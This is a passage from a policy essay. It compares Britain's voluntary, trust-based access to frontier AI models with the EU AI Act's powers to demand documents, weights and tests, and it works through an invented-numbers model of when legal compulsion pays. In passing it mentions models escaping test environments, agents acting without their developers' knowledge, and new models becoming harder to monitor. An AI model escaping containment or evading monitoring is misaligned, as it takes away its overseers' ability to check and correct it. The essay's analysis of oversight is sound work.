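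The PRA enforced the rule in 2017, when it fined the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ £17.85 million and a related securities company £8.9 million for not being open with it about enforcement action by New York's financial regulator. Under a similar rule, a developer would have had to tell the British authorities about the White House's reported request in autumn 2026, unless American law prohibited the disclosure.

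Supervision can also fail when a regulator has both legal powers and daily contact. The Financial Services Authority had both when HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, collapsed under its supervision in 2008. An official review in 2015 found that the authority had relied too heavily on the bank's own management. A defender of the trusted-partner view could add that big banks employ teams to manage their contact with regulators, which is rather like the conversation through lawyers that AISI would want to avoid.

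The biggest difference between banks and AI developers is that a bank needs the PRA's permission to operate in Britain. It also has branches, depositors and assets there that it cannot easily move. A Californian developer can sell to British customers without such permission and could leave more easily, so it would have less to lose by giving a British supervisor only the minimum required.

### What the EU can demand

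Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

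The AI Office usually starts by requesting documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may test a model itself if the documents were not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate an EU-wide risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that before demanding access, the office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The law thus includes a cooperative stage, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised.

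Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may request a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It may request everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. The developer must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging of the tests. AISI has no power to compel such access, and is not known to have received a closed model's weights.

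The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with another developer, in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are broader than those in most British proposals, but they may not apply when AISI's work is most useful, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts testing out of the law's reach (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). If they are right, the Commission could demand the weights of a model on sale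 in the EU but would have no clear right to see it a month before launch.

The Act at least makes it harder to keep a model's existence secret. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power used in training. Britain has no such rule, so AISI learns about a coming model when the developer chooses to mention it.

### Four months of enforcement

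The AI Office used its powers for the first time in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and it separately asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright, Mondaq reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given it documents about that summer's break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, citing Euronews. This is a small but direct comparison between relying on voluntary disclosure and having the legal power to demand more.

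Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Diário de Notícias that all the companies had answered the first round of questions by early November (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

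Developers have a legal duty, backed by large fines, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she said that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. The duty had therefore not made the companies as open as the regulator wanted.

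Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which would be a partly innocent explanation for the missing reports. If so, neither a fine nor a friendly relationship would have produced them. AISI's reliance on trust does not seem to have worked better, since AISI reported no private warning from Anthropic before its own July incident.

There is no public sign that the Commission has yet compelled access to a model. In September it was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November campaigners, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarised,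 they complained that the most demanding obligations still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

A shortage of people may be part of the reason. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's staff work on safety. AISI has more than twice that number of technical staff. A right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office without enough people who know how to examine them.

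### European access before and after August

The EU also sought access by agreement, and the timing allows a rough check on whether impending legal powers put developers off. In May 2026, three months before the powers applied, OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that talks with Anthropic about Mythos had gone through "four to five meetings" without a result. AISI had already tested Mythos by then.

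Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, but handed over Mythos 5 only in September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received it three months earlier. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. AISI had tested both models before release.

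On these models the trusted partner clearly did better, but it is less clear that the law was the reason. The Commission had no power to demand anything until August, and ENISA still has no such power. AISI also had more than two years of published tests behind it, and a developer might reasonably have preferred to start with the more experienced team. Companies may have kept their distance from the EU because they knew it would soon regulate them, but OpenAI made its offer despite knowing this.

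Both companies gave ENISA new models by agreement within six weeks of 2 August, which is some evidence against the view that legal powers end cooperation. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that Brussels had been negotiating for the model, and the Commission would not say whether political pressure had decided the matter. The new powers may have sped up Anthropic's decision or made no difference, but they do not seem to have made it withdraw. Four months is a short time, though, and a company could grant access to a model while its staff became more guarded in conversation, which no outsider would see.

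California has tried a lighter version of compulsion. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Marta Ziosi of the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. A year after the law passed, the report said California still needed to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reached the government, a complaint the Commission shared despite having much stronger powers.

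### An illustration with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much a law could reduce openness and still be worth having. Suppose full voluntary access to a model, including candid conversations with the developer's staff, is worth 10 to the public, and AISI gets it with probability *p*. A legal minimum, which covers the model and some documents but not candid conversations, is worth 4. AISI gets it with probability 0.95, because a few companies will defy the law or find a way round it.

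If Britain had to choose between voluntary access and the legal minimum, voluntary access would be worth 10*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that a developer cooperates, and the legal minimum would be worth 3.8. The law would be better only if developers cooperated less than 38% of the time. AISI's record with the major Western developers looks better than that, so a law that ended all voluntary cooperation would probably be a mistake.

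Few people propose such a law. Most want to add the legal minimum to what developers already give. Full access is worth 6 more than the minimum, but developers might stop giving some of that extra access once their lawyers get involved. If *c* is the share they still give, the combination is worth 3.8 + 6*pc*, which is more than voluntary access alone when *c* is greater than (10*p* − 3.8) / (6*p*).

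| Chance of voluntary access (*p*) | Voluntary access alone | Share of the extra that must survive (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | None; the law pays even if all of it is lost |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | More than 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | More than about 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | More than 1, so the law cannot pay unless it makes developers more open |

If developers cooperate four times in five, the law is worthwhile only if it sacrifices no more than about an eighth of the extra openness, but if they cooperate half the time, it can sacrifice more than half and still be worthwhile. Two people who agree about how lawyers behave can therefore disagree about the law because they assume different rates of cooperation, one with AISI's tests of GPT-5 in mind and the other with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

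The sums treat *p* as fixed, but a company that knows the state can insist may cooperate more readily, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect. The sums also value the legal minimum at 4, but a law on the EU's model that clearly covered unreleased models could be worth much more, and one that applied only after launch might be worth less. They leave out the value of a power to delay a release and the cost of a regulator. Nobody has measured *c*. The environmental studies suggest that enforcement need not reduce self-reporting, but they concern permits and emissions, not what scientists tell each other.

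The most serious omission is that developers may withhold full access to the models that most need testing. Suppose a developer makes ten models, nine of them fairly harmless and one dangerous. It grants full access with probability 0.85 for each harmless model but only 0.35 for the dangerous one, because its staff have begun to suspect what AISI would find. The average is still 0.8, which makes the law look hard to justify. But for the dangerous model, voluntary access is worth only 3.5, so the legal minimum would be better even if the developer stopped all cooperation beyond it.

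Supporters of a statute should apply the same test to their own figure of 0.95. A company that suspected a serious fault would also have the most reason to fight a legal demand in court or hand over a harmless version. If the US government banned the transfer of the most dangerous American models, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, the chance of getting one under British law could fall close to zero.
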